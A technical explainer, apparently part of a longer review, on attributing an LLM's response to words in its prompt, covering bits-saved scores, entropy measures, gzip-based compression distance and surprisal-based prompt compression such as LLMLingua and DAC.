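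Zintgraf and colleagues noticed the same effect in images, where a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the classification and is hard to predict from its neighbors. They consider this an improvement because it lowers the scores of redundant pixels. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) repeat Cífka and Liutkus's caution that a high value of a related score shows how much new information a token adds to the context, rather than how important it is for the prediction. The bits-saved score is a good measure of what a word adds to the others, but a developer who wants to know what would happen if the word were different needs to replace it.

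The score also depends on how well the model predicts the prompt. Kim and colleagues took their weights from BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, with and without extra training on movie reviews. The extra training cut the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The sentiment classifier was the same each time, so only the predictability of the two words changed.

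Shilpika and colleagues take the weights from the same model they are examining. Scores can therefore differ between models because the models assign different weights, not just because their answers rely on a word to different degrees. If a weaker model gave "France" a weight of only 0.5 in the longer prompt, the word would score 0.98 bits instead of 0.03, even if both models relied on it equally for their answer.

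Treating several tokens as unknown at once can recover the hidden effect. Kim and colleagues' formula for two tokens sums over every pair that could fill the two positions. In the longer prompt, "French" scores 0 on its own, because once the country is known, the language does not change the probability of "Paris". If treating both words as unknown returns the weight of "France" to 0.2, the pair scores 2.26 bits. However, with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the full sum for one pair of positions has more than 900 million terms.

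### The cost of a whole vocabulary

Even for single tokens, the method takes a lot of computation. It requires a separate pass through the model for every vocabulary token v at each prompt position, and each pass gives the probability of both the words after v and the response. A prompt of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 therefore require 1.5 million passes, compared with 31 for leave-one-out. Shilpika and colleagues ran the full sum on an A100, a data-center GPU, and found that the computing time grew with the vocabulary. They also had to make the GPU repeat its arithmetic exactly, since log-probabilities otherwise vary slightly between runs, and this slowed the computation further.

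They took no shortcut, but suggest summing over only the most probable tokens in future work. Kim and colleagues had already tested this on a sentiment classifier:

| Candidates kept at each position | Average number | Correlation with the full sum |
|---|---|---|
| Weight above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Weight above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Weight above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 most likely | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
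| The 100 most likely | 100 | 0.9823 |

Keeping tokens above a weight threshold works better than keeping a fixed number because positions differ in how many tokens fit them. Keeping the 33 or so tokens with weights above 0.001 matched the full sum more closely than always keeping 100. For a 30-token prompt, a threshold of 0.00001 would reduce the number of passes from about 916,000 to about 24,000.

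This result is hard to carry over to a language model that writes free text. BERT reads in both directions and computes all the weights for a position in one pass, so Kim and colleagues knew which candidates to drop before running the classifier. With Bayes' rule, a token's weight is available only after the pass that the shortcut is meant to avoid. One could choose candidates by their probability given only the preceding words, but this may drop tokens that the following words make likely. At the start of a prompt, where there are no preceding words, this probability would be a very poor guide.

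The other difficulty is that a long response has a tiny probability. A classifier's chosen class usually has a probability well above a half, so dropping a candidate with a weight of 0.00001 can't change the average much. But suppose a response has a probability of one in a million, and a candidate with a weight of 0.00001 would raise it to 0.5. That candidate alone adds five in a million to the average, five times the response's original probability. Including it makes the token's score clearly negative, while dropping it could leave the score near zero. The shortcut therefore needs to be tested separately on generated text.

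### Contextual entropy and replacement entropy

A score near zero can mean that the context gives the word away or that the response doesn't depend on it. The contextual entropy, a second measure from Shilpika and colleagues, helps to separate these cases. It states how uncertain the model is about the token at a position, given the rest of the prompt:

S = −Σ w(v) · log₂ w(v)

It is 0 if only one token fits and grows as more tokens become plausible. Shilpika and colleagues compute it once from the prompt alone and once with the response added to the context. They also compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of weights, which is 0 if the response leaves the weights unchanged:

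KL = Σ w(v) · log₂ [ w(v) / w′(v) ]

where w′(v) is the weight of v once the response is known. The table below gives these measures in bits for the two "France" prompts, assuming that France and four equally likely alternatives fit the position. The last column is for "Alice", assuming that 512 names are equally likely and that the name has no effect on the response.

| | "France", short prompt | "France", long prompt | "Alice" |
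|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 2.26 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Entropy without the response | 2.32 | 0.18 | 9 |
| Entropy with the response | 0.34 | less than 0.01 | 9 |
| KL divergence | 2.93 | 0.10 | 0 |

"France" in the long prompt and "Alice" both score about zero, but only "Alice" has a high entropy. If many words would fit a position and the response doesn't help the model predict which one was there, the word has little influence. If the entropy is low, the score is weak evidence either way, and the only way to find out whether the word has influence is to replace it.

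Shilpika and colleagues use the entropy mainly to judge the model's training. They found that tokens with scores near zero mostly had low entropy, except in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models they tested. They call a token with a near-zero score and a high entropy a noise token, and argue that such tokens should be rare if the model has learned its training distribution well and the prompt is reasonable. But the number of noise tokens also depends on the prompt. "Alice" is an example, because even a perfect model couldn't guess her name and wouldn't need it to name the capital. All the models received the same prompts, so the differences between them may still be informative, but GPT-2 and GPT-Neo differ from the newer models in many ways besides how far their training converged. Shilpika and colleagues plan to compare successive versions of a single model during training, which would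 be a fairer test.

Their third measure, replacement entropy, uses new responses. At each position they take the most probable candidates until the weights add up to 90%, have the model respond to the prompt with each candidate in place, and count how often each response occurs. If eight candidates produce one response four times, another twice and two others once each, the replacement entropy is 1.75 bits. If all eight produce the same response, it is 0. Responses varied more, and matched the original less often, as the attribution score moved away from zero in either direction.

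This result supports the score less than it appears to. In the longer "France" prompt, "France" alone exceeds 90%, so the list contains no replacements. The model receives the original prompt again and, if it always picks the most likely token, writes the original response. The replacement entropy is then 0, even though "Spain" would have changed the answer. Predictable words therefore get low values on both measures because of how the measures work. Another weakness is that exact matching counts two responses as different even if they differ by only a comma.

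### Eight small models and seven prompts

Shilpika and colleagues tested eight open models, from GPT-2 (137 million parameters) to Qwen3 (1.7 billion). They adapted seven prompts from standard benchmarks. Four are unfinished stories for the model to continue, one asks when the Cassini space probe was launched, one asks what "it" refers to in a sentence about a water bottle, and one asks what year Albert Einstein visited Mars. Each model answered each prompt using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and top-p decoding, which samples from the most likely tokens. For top-p, they explained the most frequent of 500 responses.

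In the water bottle prompt, the labels "Sentence" and "Question" received high scores, though "Sentence" scored lower in GPT-Neo, which splits it into two tokens. "Passage", the label in the Cassini prompt, also scored lower, and all the models split it. The splitting may partly explain the lower scores, because each piece of a word helps to predict the other, which reduces the maximum score either can receive. A low score for the token "age" therefore doesn't show that the whole word "Passage" had little effect.

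Shilpika and colleagues also examined three unusual tokens, all in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. One was the question mark in "When was the Cassini launched?" Its attribution score was near zero, but the KL divergence at its position was 12.15, far higher than for other tokens with near-zero scores. The response began with "1997?", as if continuing the question. With that response in its context, the model gave "in" a higher probability than the question mark, which would produce "launched in 1997?" The attribution score doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the probability of the token that was actually there, while the KL divergence covers all the candidates. A large KL divergence beside a near-zero score is therefore a useful warning that the response changed the model's predictions in a way the score doesn't show.

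Another was "police", in a story that begins with a police officer walking into a room. Adding the response slightly raised the word's contextual entropy, whereas a response normally makes a token easier to guess. The model also ranked "customs" and "security" above "police". Shilpika and colleagues suggest that this reflects US English in its training data, but one word in one prompt is very weak evidence for that. *Explainable AI for Science*, a set of slides by Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), also reports a KL divergence of just 0.0075 for "police", so the response barely changed the model's weights.

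The last of the three led to a successful edit. The token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence", as in "Sentence". The original response answered "1997" in a confused format and then began to discuss the sentence's grammar. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" produced the more coherent "The answer is 1997", again followed by remarks on grammar. Changing only the second token, which gives the nonsense word "Passentence", had the same effect.

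The negative score meant that other tokens, such as "entence", would have made the original response more probable, since that response talks about a "sentence". The score didn't predict this improvement. The edit happened to make a different response even more probable. Negative scores can point to words worth changing, but they don't indicate whether the new response will be better.

### Comparison with other attribution methods

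Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with five other methods:

- LIME, which fits a linear surrogate to the results of many perturbations.
- Occlusion, which masks or replaces one token or span at a time and measures the change.
- Input × gradient, which multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient.
- Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at points between the actual input and a neutral one.
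- ReAGent, which replaces random groups of tokens with plausible alternatives and keeps updating the scores.

ReAGent repeatedly replaces 30% of the prompt's tokens with words from another model. If the probability of the target token falls, the importance scores of the replaced tokens rise and those of the others fall. The process stops once the target stays among the model's three most likely tokens when the lowest-scoring 70% of the prompt is replaced.

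The comparison used four measures of faithfulness: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion test and infidelity. The deletion test replaces the highest-scored tokens one after another and averages the drops in the response's score. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how random changes to the prompt affect the response's score. If the predicted fall is 3 and the actual fall is 5, the squared error is 4.

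The comparison covered six of the eight models because the software for the other methods didn't support the two OLMo models. ReAGent also couldn't run on Llama. Shilpika and colleagues chart the results and report that in most cases their score did better than the other methods or came "within a close range". They give no average margin or count of wins, and "within a close range" includes cases where their method did worse. The result suggests that the score is competitive on these prompts, but it doesn't establish that 1.5 million passes produce a better ranking than a few dozen.

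Seven prompts are too few to show which method is better. If two methods were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance that one beat the other on at least six of the seven prompts. Testing more models on the same prompts helps less than it seems to, because a prompt that suits one method may suit it in every model. By comparison, Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six models with 200 story questions, 238 biographies and between 37 and 149 prompts of a third kind. The comparison by Shilpika and colleagues also uses only small models, so it can't show how the method performs on the much larger models most people use.

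Shilpika and colleagues also stress that their score has no settings to choose, whereas LIME requires choosing a number of samples and ReAGent a share of tokens to replace. They propose using the score to tune such methods. Having no settings makes the score easier to reproduce, but a method tuned to agree with it would also give "France" in the longer prompt a score near zero.

They didn't establish in advance which words influenced any of the responses. They could have done a simple check with the Cassini prompt by changing "1997" in the passage to "1995" to see whether the model copies the year from the passage or recalls it from training. If it copies the year, "1997" should rank near the top. The third kind of prompt in Zhao and Shan's experiments also contains a word that probably influences the response. One such prompt mentions landing in Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence, and ends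 with "I was staying in the capital", so the model should continue with Tokyo.

Kim and colleagues came closest to such a check, using movie reviews in which people had labeled individual words as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 72% of the positive words were among the ten highest-scored tokens in a sentence, compared with 64% when the method replaced each token with a blank. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when using blanks. The labels reflect which words carry sentiment for human readers, so the test measures plausibility. The top-ten measure is also lenient for short sentences, where ten tokens can be a large part of the text.

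A planted sentence would be a stricter test, though its wording matters. In "End every answer with the word heron", thousands of words could replace "heron", so its maximum score is high and it should score many bits when the model follows the instruction. "Word" is easy to guess from its neighbors and would score near zero. If the same instruction appeared twice in the prompt, each "heron" would make the other predictable, and both could score near zero even if the model followed the instruction every time.

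## Comparing outputs with an ordinary compressor such as gzip

Counting the bits a word saves requires the model's probabilities, but compression can also help someone who has only the text of the answers. A general-purpose compressor such as gzip can measure how much an answer changes when a word is missing from the prompt:

1. Generate an answer x to the full prompt.
2. Remove one word from the prompt and generate a new answer y.
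3. Compress x, y and the joined text xy, and record the three sizes.
4. Compute the distance between x and y from those sizes, and use it as the word's attribution score.

If the model samples its answers, each prompt needs several of them, as with masking.

### Normalized compression distance

gzip looks for strings of characters that have already occurred and replaces each one with a short reference to the earlier copy. If y repeats much of x, the joined text therefore compresses to little more than x alone. The normalized compression distance (NCD) turns this saving into a score. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, define it as

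NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size in bytes. The numerator is the number of extra bytes needed for the answer with the larger compressed size when the compressor already has the other one. The denominator is the size of that answer compressed alone. An NCD near 0 means that one answer mostly repeats the other, and an NCD near 1 means that neither helps to compress the other. Real compressors can give values slightly above 1.

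The sizes below are illustrative. The prompt is "Answer briefly. It will rain in Oslo tomorrow. What should I pack?", and the original answer compresses to 200 bytes.

| Word removed | New answer (bytes) | Both answers joined (bytes) | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| briefly | 800 | 936 | (936 − 200) / 800 = 0.92 |
| rain | 190 | 345 | (345 − 190) / 200 = 0.78 |
| Oslo | 210 | 280 | (280 − 200) / 210 = 0.38 |
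| tomorrow | 200 | 210 | (210 − 200) / 200 = 0.05 |

Much of the score for "briefly" comes from length alone. The joined text can't compress to much less than the larger answer does by itself, so the NCD is at least about 1 − 200/800, or 0.75. "Briefly" would score that much even if the long answer contained the short one word for word. This is reasonable if a change in length counts as influence, but it can hide which words affect the content. Length caused a related problem in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026), which used gzip to compare human and model writing. The paper restricted its main comparison to texts of 466 to 489 words because a text's compressibility depends on its length.

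### No direct test of the ranking

No published study appears to have ranked prompt words by NCD and checked the ranking against words known to affect the output. The evidence for the method comes from experiments on other tasks.

The closest match is the ZIP score (Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation), which doesn't use compression despite its name. Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, replace each word of a prompt with synonyms or related words, or delete it, and measure how often the model's answer changes. They tested the score on 20 short prompts, such as "Say the word green", in which a key word determines the correct output. On GPT-4o mini, the ZIP score ranked the key word first in 90% of the prompts, compared with 60% for LIME.

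The same prompts could test NCD, but most of the correct outputs are single words, which give gzip almost nothing to compare. A fairer test would use prompts with answers of a paragraph or more, and key words that change those answers. It should also check whether compression works better than a simpler measure, such as the share of words that two answers have in common.

Unlike distances based on embeddings, NCD would avoid the circularity of fitting an attribution method to the same kind of measure used to test it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a text-only version of LIME that also generates a new answer for each altered prompt. It compares the answers using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. It doesn't use cosine similarity between sentence embeddings for this, partly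 because the paper's faithfulness tests use that measure and would favor a method fitted to it.

### Choosing a compressor

Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, tested whether compressors that make smaller files also give better distances for text classification. They labeled each test text using the labeled examples nearest to it by NCD, with 5 to 100 examples per class. They compared three ordinary compressors with RWKV 169M, a small language model that becomes a compressor when combined with arithmetic coding. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the language model itself.

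| Dataset | RWKV 169M | zstd | gzip | LZMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 24.8% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 107.0% |
| 20News | 20.4% | 59.6% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| DBpedia | 24.8% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 111.5% |

RWKV made by far the smallest files on all three datasets, but it classified texts better than the ordinary compressors on AGNews, about as well on 20News, and worse on DBpedia. GPT-2 and OPT, two other small language models, also classified texts better than gzip on AGNews and worse on DBpedia. LZMA made the texts of two datasets larger, yet it classified about as well as gzip and zstd. File size alone is therefore a poor guide to which compressor will rank prompt words best.

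In their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues suggest that language models give unpredictable distances because joined texts are unlike the models' training text. The same problem could arise in attribution, where the joined text is one answer followed immediately by another answer to nearly the same prompt.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used NCD to measure how differently 38 language models respond to the same open-ended prompts. Attribution would compare the same kind of text. Their main compressor was PPMd, which predicts each byte from the bytes before it and updates its predictions as it reads. On a subset of 16 models and 15 prompts, they compared PPMd with gzip, LZMA and context tree weighting (CTW), which combines predictions based on preceding contexts of different lengths.

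| Compressor | Rank correlation with PPMd | Mean NCD | Share of distances at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd | – | 0.787 | 2.8% |
| gzip | 0.958 | 0.769 | 0.7% |
| LZMA | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.0% |
| CTW | 0.884 | 0.932 | 38.1% |

The compressors ranked pairs of models similarly, but more than a third of CTW's distances were close to the maximum. If that happened in attribution, many prompt words would have nearly the same score. The mean distance also differs between compressors, so a score of 0.8 from gzip isn't comparable with 0.8 from LZMA.

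The high correlations probably overstate how well the compressors would agree when scoring prompt words. Each correlation compares averages over up to 15 prompts, which smooth out differences on single answers, but an attribution score may depend on just one pair of answers. Agreement between compressors also doesn't show that any of them ranks words correctly.

PPMd can use similarities that gzip mostly misses. Tieman and Markou created artificial sequences that shared either exact phrases or only the tendency of certain bytes to follow others. Sharing only the tendency reduced the compressed size of one sequence, when encoded after the other, by 12.8 percentage points with PPMd but only 3.4 with gzip. This could help PPMd detect a common style in two answers that repeat few phrases, but it isn't evidence that PPMd can recognize a shared meaning.

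NCD also depends on how often each character occurs, regardless of order. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, computed the distances between the shuffled responses, and used regression to remove the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances explained. Pairs of models with a larger corrected NCD shared fewer benchmark errors, whereas the trend for uncorrected NCD was slight and in the opposite direction.

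The same correction could work across the words of a prompt, though it isn't always desirable. If removing "in French" makes the model answer in English, the change in letter frequencies is part of the phrase's effect. A developer interested only in how the model arranges its words would still want to correct for that change.

### Small edits

Small edits to a text can change its gzip output a lot. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted 10% of the characters from 80,000 samples of their training data, which was mainly source code. They measured how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the old compressed output into the new one, relative to its length. The change was much larger for gzip than for a tokenizer, and a compressor based on a language model fell in between.

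This is a good reason not to compare two gzip files byte by byte, but it is weak evidence against NCD. NCD uses only the sizes of the files, which can stay almost the same when their contents change completely.

Small edits affect NCD mainly by breaking up repeated strings. If two answers differ by one sentence in the middle, gzip can encode the rest of the second answer with a few long references to the first. Deleting every tenth character would break the same text into nine-character pieces, each needing its own reference. Many small changes, such as a switch from British to American spelling, may therefore raise the NCD more than one larger change to the content.

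### Very short and very long answers

*Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* proves that NCD behaves like a proper distance if the compressor is "normal". One requirement is that two copies of a text compress to hardly more than the compressed size of one, so that identical texts have a distance near 0. gzip can fail this requirement when answers are very short or very long.

gzip adds at least 18 bytes of header and trailer to every file. With standard settings, its encoding of a word or two takes about two bytes more than the text itself, so a three-letter answer becomes 23 bytes:

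| Answers compared | First alone (bytes) | Second alone (bytes) | Joined (bytes) | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "No" | 23 | 22 | 25 | 3/23 = 0.13 |
| "Yes" and "Yes" | 23 | 23 | 26 | 3/23 = 0.13 |

An unchanged answer and a reversed answer get the same score. The fixed 20 bytes cancel in the numerator of the NCD but not in the denominator, so they make every distance between short answers look small. Subtracting 20 bytes from each size would raise both scores in the table to 1.0 but still wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because gzip finds no repeat it can use in "YesYes".

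The overhead also distorts averages over many user questions. A question with one-word answers adds little to a prompt word's average score, even if removing the word changes every answer. Short answers are common enough for this to matter. A quarter of the responses that Tieman and Markou collected were no longer than about 245 bytes, and a tenth were no longer than about 73. Hadad and colleagues also found that human and model text differed less in compressibility in short, fragmented social media posts.

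Very long answers cause the opposite error. gzip can refer back only 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of English. If the original and new answers are identical and 40 kilobytes long, every matching passage is 40 kilobytes back, which is too far for gzip to use. It has to compress the second copy from scratch, so the NCD is close to 1 although nothing has changed. In their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues recommend keeping the joined text within the 32-kilobyte limit.

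Most chatbot answers are far below this limit. About 95% of the responses in Tieman and Markou's collection were 4,000 bytes or shorter, so a joined pair would usually take up less than a quarter of the window. The limit matters more for long reports and code files, or when someone joins many sampled answers into one file before comparing them. Tieman and Markou found that joining 50 responses pushed distances toward the maximum even with PPMd, so they compared responses in pairs and averaged the results.

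### Changes in wording and changes in meaning

A compressor compares strings of characters without any information about their meaning, which is the most serious problem for attribution. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) describes compressors as "purely syntactical" for this reason. A model might answer a question about a museum with "Yes, you can visit the museum today without booking a ticket in advance." The table compares this answer with two others. The sizes are illustrative, with 90 bytes for the original.

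| New answer | Alone (bytes) | Joined with the original (bytes) | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, you can't visit the museum today without booking a ticket in advance. | 91 | 100 | 0.11 |
| Entry is open this afternoon, and there is no need to reserve. | 80 | 147 | 0.74 |

The first answer reverses the original but repeats nearly all of its words, while the second gives almost the same advice in different words. A prompt word whose removal caused the reversal would therefore rank far below one whose removal caused the paraphrase.

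These errors may be less common than the example suggests, because texts with different meanings usually use different words. Across 703 pairs of models, Tieman and Markou found a rank correlation of 0.66 between uncorrected NCD and a distance based on embeddings. But this is an average over varied, open-ended prompts. Removing one word from a prompt often produces an answer with nearly the same wording, and a single "not" can then be the most important difference.

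Removing common words from the answers before compressing them could make this worse. *Analysis and study on text representation to improve the accuracy* (2012) reports that removing the most frequent words improved the grouping of documents by NCD, while removing the least frequent words didn't. But "no" and "not" are among the most frequent words in English, so this step could delete the only evidence that an answer had been reversed.

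For questions with a definite answer, extracting the answer and checking whether it changed is safer. Gohari Sadr and colleagues do this for classification tasks. NCD is better suited to longer answers when a developer wants to know which prompt words affect the wording, format or length. The developer still needs to check the outputs for reversed statements before concluding that a word with a low NCD had little influence.

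## Ranking prompt tokens by their own surprisal

The methods described so far score a word by altering the prompt and measuring how the response changes. Scoring tokens by their surprisal takes far less compute and doesn't require a response. A small language model processes the prompt once, and each token's surprisal becomes its score. Developers use this ranking for prompt compression, which drops the tokens that seem least important so that the main model has less text to process. A word can be surprising without affecting the answer, so the tokens that remain aren't necessarily the ones that mattered to it.

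Papers on compression often call surprisal "self-information" or "information entropy", or state it as perplexity. A token's perplexity is 2 raised to the power of its surprisal in bits, so a surprisal of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 8. Both measures rank tokens in the same order. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) treats perplexity as a "viable metric" of a token's importance, on the grounds that removing low-perplexity tokens has little effect on a model's understanding of the text.

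### How LLMLingua drops predictable tokens

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, designed their method for prompts that contain an instruction, several worked examples and a question. They built on Selective Context, an earlier method that drops phrases with low surprisal. LLMLingua works as follows:

1. Give each part of the prompt a budget. By default the instruction keeps 85% of its tokens and the question 90%, and the examples get what is left. If a 1,000-token prompt has to shrink to 300 tokens, and the instruction and question have 100 tokens each, they keep 175 between them and leave 125 for the examples.
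2. Compute the perplexity of each whole example with the small model. Keep the examples with the highest values, up to twice the examples' budget.
3. Divide the remaining prompt into segments of 100 tokens.
4. Compute the perplexity of each token in the first segment. Set a threshold that leaves as many tokens as the budget allows, and drop the tokens below it.
5. Repeat step 4 for the next segment, with the compressed version of the earlier segments in front of it instead of the original.

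Jiang and colleagues also fine-tune the small model on text from the large one, to bring the two models' probabilities closer together.

Suppose the words in the segment "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow" have surprisals of 4, 2, 6, 1, 9 and 3 bits, and the budget allows half of the words. The threshold then falls between 3 and 4 bits, and the compressed text is "It rain Oslo". "Oslo" scores highest because so many places could follow "in". In the packing example, removing "rain" added 5 bits to the code length of the response and removing "Oslo" added only 1, so ranking by surprisal puts these two words in the wrong order.

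LLMLingua compressed prompts with little loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 78.9% with a full prompt of 2,366 tokens and 77.3% with a compressed prompt of 117. Selective Context used the same small model and kept 157 tokens, but GPT-3.5 Turbo then solved only 44.2%, less than the 48.8% it solved with no examples. Since both methods rank by surprisal, the ranking alone can't explain LLMLingua's higher score. At about 450 tokens, LLMLingua scored 79.1%, compared with 73.6% without the budget step and 72.9% when it compressed the whole prompt in one pass.

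In one of these tests, Jiang and colleagues chose examples at random instead of by perplexity, and the score fell to 72.8%. Choosing by perplexity therefore worked better than choosing at random on this dataset, but this doesn't show that perplexity correctly ranks the tokens within the examples.

The budgets also make it hard to read the surviving tokens as a ranking. Each segment has its own threshold, so a token dropped from an example may have a higher surprisal than one kept in the question. Jiang and colleagues protect the instruction and the question because they expect these parts to influence the answer directly, an expectation that isn't derived from the perplexities. Their stated goal is for the compressed prompt to produce nearly the same distribution of responses as the original, but LLMLingua doesn't use any responses to choose tokens.

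The best argument for using surprisal anyway is that a model can restore a missing token if the preceding words make it almost certain. GPT-4 restored a complete nine-step solution from one of LLMLingua's compressed prompts. The argument holds for nearly certain tokens whose absence is noticeable, but it fails when the shortened text reads as a complete sentence with a different meaning.

### A rare name and a common "not"

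In this example, the prompt is "Ms Wojciechowska should not take ibuprofen. Can she take it? Answer yes or no." and the model answers "No". The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal | Extra bits for "No" when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciechowska | about 1 in a million | 20 bits | 0 |
| not | 1 in 4 | 2 bits | 5 |

The name is very surprising, but the answer would be the same for any patient. "Not" is a common word after "should", but removing it turns the prompt into a recommendation for ibuprofen and lowers the probability of "No" from 0.96 to 0.03. A compressor with a threshold of 3 bits would keep the name and drop the "not". The main model would have no cue to restore it, because the shortened prompt still reads as complete.

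A better threshold wouldn't fix the problem, because an attribution score has to change when the response does, and a prompt token's surprisal doesn't depend on the response. If the prompt asked "What is the patient's surname?", the name would be decisive and "not" would hardly matter. Their surprisals would still be 20 and 2 bits, because a token's surprisal depends only on the words before it.

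Johnson (2026), in *The Perplexity Paradox*, argues that the same mismatch affects numbers in maths problems. In "The farmer has 15 apples", the sentence makes it easy to predict that a number will appear, so the compressor drops "15" although the answer depends on it. This explanation confuses predicting that a number comes next with predicting which one. Many numbers could precede "apples", so "15" should still have a surprisal of several bits.

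The measurements are inconclusive. Across 723 tokens, mean perplexity was 9,195 for numbers and 11,697 for ordinary content words. But the standard deviations were 58,973 and 108,283, and there were only 54 numbers and 105 content words, so a difference this large could easily be chance. A few enormous values dominate such averages, so comparing surprisals would have been more informative. Johnson also reports a mean perplexity of 2.03 for the tokens the compressor removed. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a probability of one half, so many of these tokens were probably far from certain.

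Another experiment in the paper gives clearer evidence of influence. When Johnson put the function signature, the line that names a function and its inputs, back into compressed programming prompts, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 5.3% to 39.3%, and errors about undefined names fell from 86.1% to 6.1%. This result is hard to reconcile with Johnson's claim that compression preserves code syntax because the syntax has high perplexity, since putting the signatures back would have changed little if they had survived compression.

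### Conditioning on the user's question

Surprisal can take the user's question into account. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, adapted the method to prompts that contain many documents, most of them irrelevant. They first rank whole documents by how well each one predicts the question. Within the remaining documents, they score each token by its contrastive perplexity:

s(i) = perplexity(token i | preceding words) − perplexity(token i | question, preceding words)

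The score is high if the question makes the token much easier to predict. If the compressor instead placed the question first and ranked tokens by perplexity alone, it would drop the relevant tokens, because the question would make them predictable.

Suppose the question asks who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. In a document about the prize, "Röntgen" might have a surprisal of 12 bits without the question and 9 with it. A name in an unrelated document might have 12 bits either way. Scoring each name by how much the question lowers its surprisal gives "Röntgen" 3 bits and the other name 0, whereas plain surprisal gives both 12.

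Jiang and colleagues state that contrastive perplexity is equivalent to conditional pointwise mutual information, which measures how much seeing one piece of text changes the probability a model assigns to another. The equivalence is exact if the formula subtracts surprisals. If it subtracts perplexities, a fall from 1,024 to 512 counts for far more than a fall from 4 to 2, although both reduce surprisal by 1 bit.

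On question-answering prompts where the fifth document contained the answer, the plain perplexities looked random, while tokens with high contrastive perplexity clustered near that document. On the NaturalQuestions dataset, LongLLMLingua improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance by up to 21.4% while using about a quarter of the tokens. Selective Context and the original LLMLingua sometimes performed worse on this dataset than giving the model no documents.

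Using the question to score prompt words is better than ignoring it, but the scores still don't measure how the words affect the response. If a hostile document contained the sentence "Reply in French", the words in that sentence would probably get low scores because they have little to do with a question about physics, yet they could change every word of the answer. A passage about the prize ceremony could score well without affecting the answer. Using the response instead of the question would come much closer to attribution. The resulting score would be similar to the bits-saved score, but would use only the preceding words as context. However, this requires having the response before compressing the prompt, which defeats the purpose of compression.

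### Adding attention to the score

*DAC* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) combines surprisal with attention. It adds up the attention each token receives from every position in the text, averages the total over the model's layers and heads, and either multiplies it by the token's surprisal or takes a weighted sum of the two. Multiplication could correct the ibuprofen example. If "not" had a total attention of 3 and the name 0.2, their scores would be 2 × 3 = 6 and 20 × 0.2 = 4, so "not" would rank higher.

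A token's surprisal and the attention it receives are almost uncorrelated. Their average correlation in Qwen2-7B was 0.095 across 200 text sequences from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. Zhao and colleagues also removed the 10% of prompt tokens with the most attention. On three question-answering datasets, this hurt the answers more than removing tokens at random. A compressor that uses surprisal alone may therefore discard many tokens that the model needs.

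DAC is not an attribution method, because the total attention it uses describes how prompt tokens attend to each other, with no response involved. Total attention also depends partly on a token's position. The model reads from left to right, so the first token can receive attention from every position and the last token only from itself.

Another weakness of surprisal is that the scores change during compression. In "Palm Coast", "Coast" is easy to predict after "Palm" but becomes surprising once "Palm" is gone. DAC, by Zhao and colleagues, therefore recomputes the surprisals in up to 15 stages and avoids dropping neighboring tokens in the same stage. Across the LongBench tasks, DAC scored 4.03 points higher than other methods that use surprisal, and 1.33 points higher than the best earlier compressor.

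### Keeping the top, bottom or random half

If a ranking identifies the tokens that matter, a prompt made of its top half should work better than one made of a random half, and the bottom half should do worst. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) ran this comparison, but with rankings from GlobEnc and DecompX rather than surprisal. Both methods trace how each token contributes to the internal computation of the small model BERT. GlobEnc follows attention and the size of the vectors that attention mixes, while DecompX also covers the other parts of the network.

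They sampled 1,000 items from each dataset and included Selective Context, which does use surprisal, as a baseline. The table shows the share of correct answers when each method kept half of the prompt. The sentiment and maths results are for o3-mini, and the question-answering results are for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The random row shows results from two separate runs.

| Tokens kept | Sentiment | Commonsense questions | Maths |
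|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.957 | 0.880 | 0.961 |
| Top half, GlobEnc | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.332 |
| Top half, DecompX | 0.641 | 0.774 | 0.533 |
| Half kept by Selective Context | 0.671 | 0.750 | 0.280 |
| Random half | 0.886, 0.893 | 0.713, 0.734 | 0.058, 0.011 |
| Bottom half, GlobEnc | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.014 |
| Bottom half, DecompX | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.014 |

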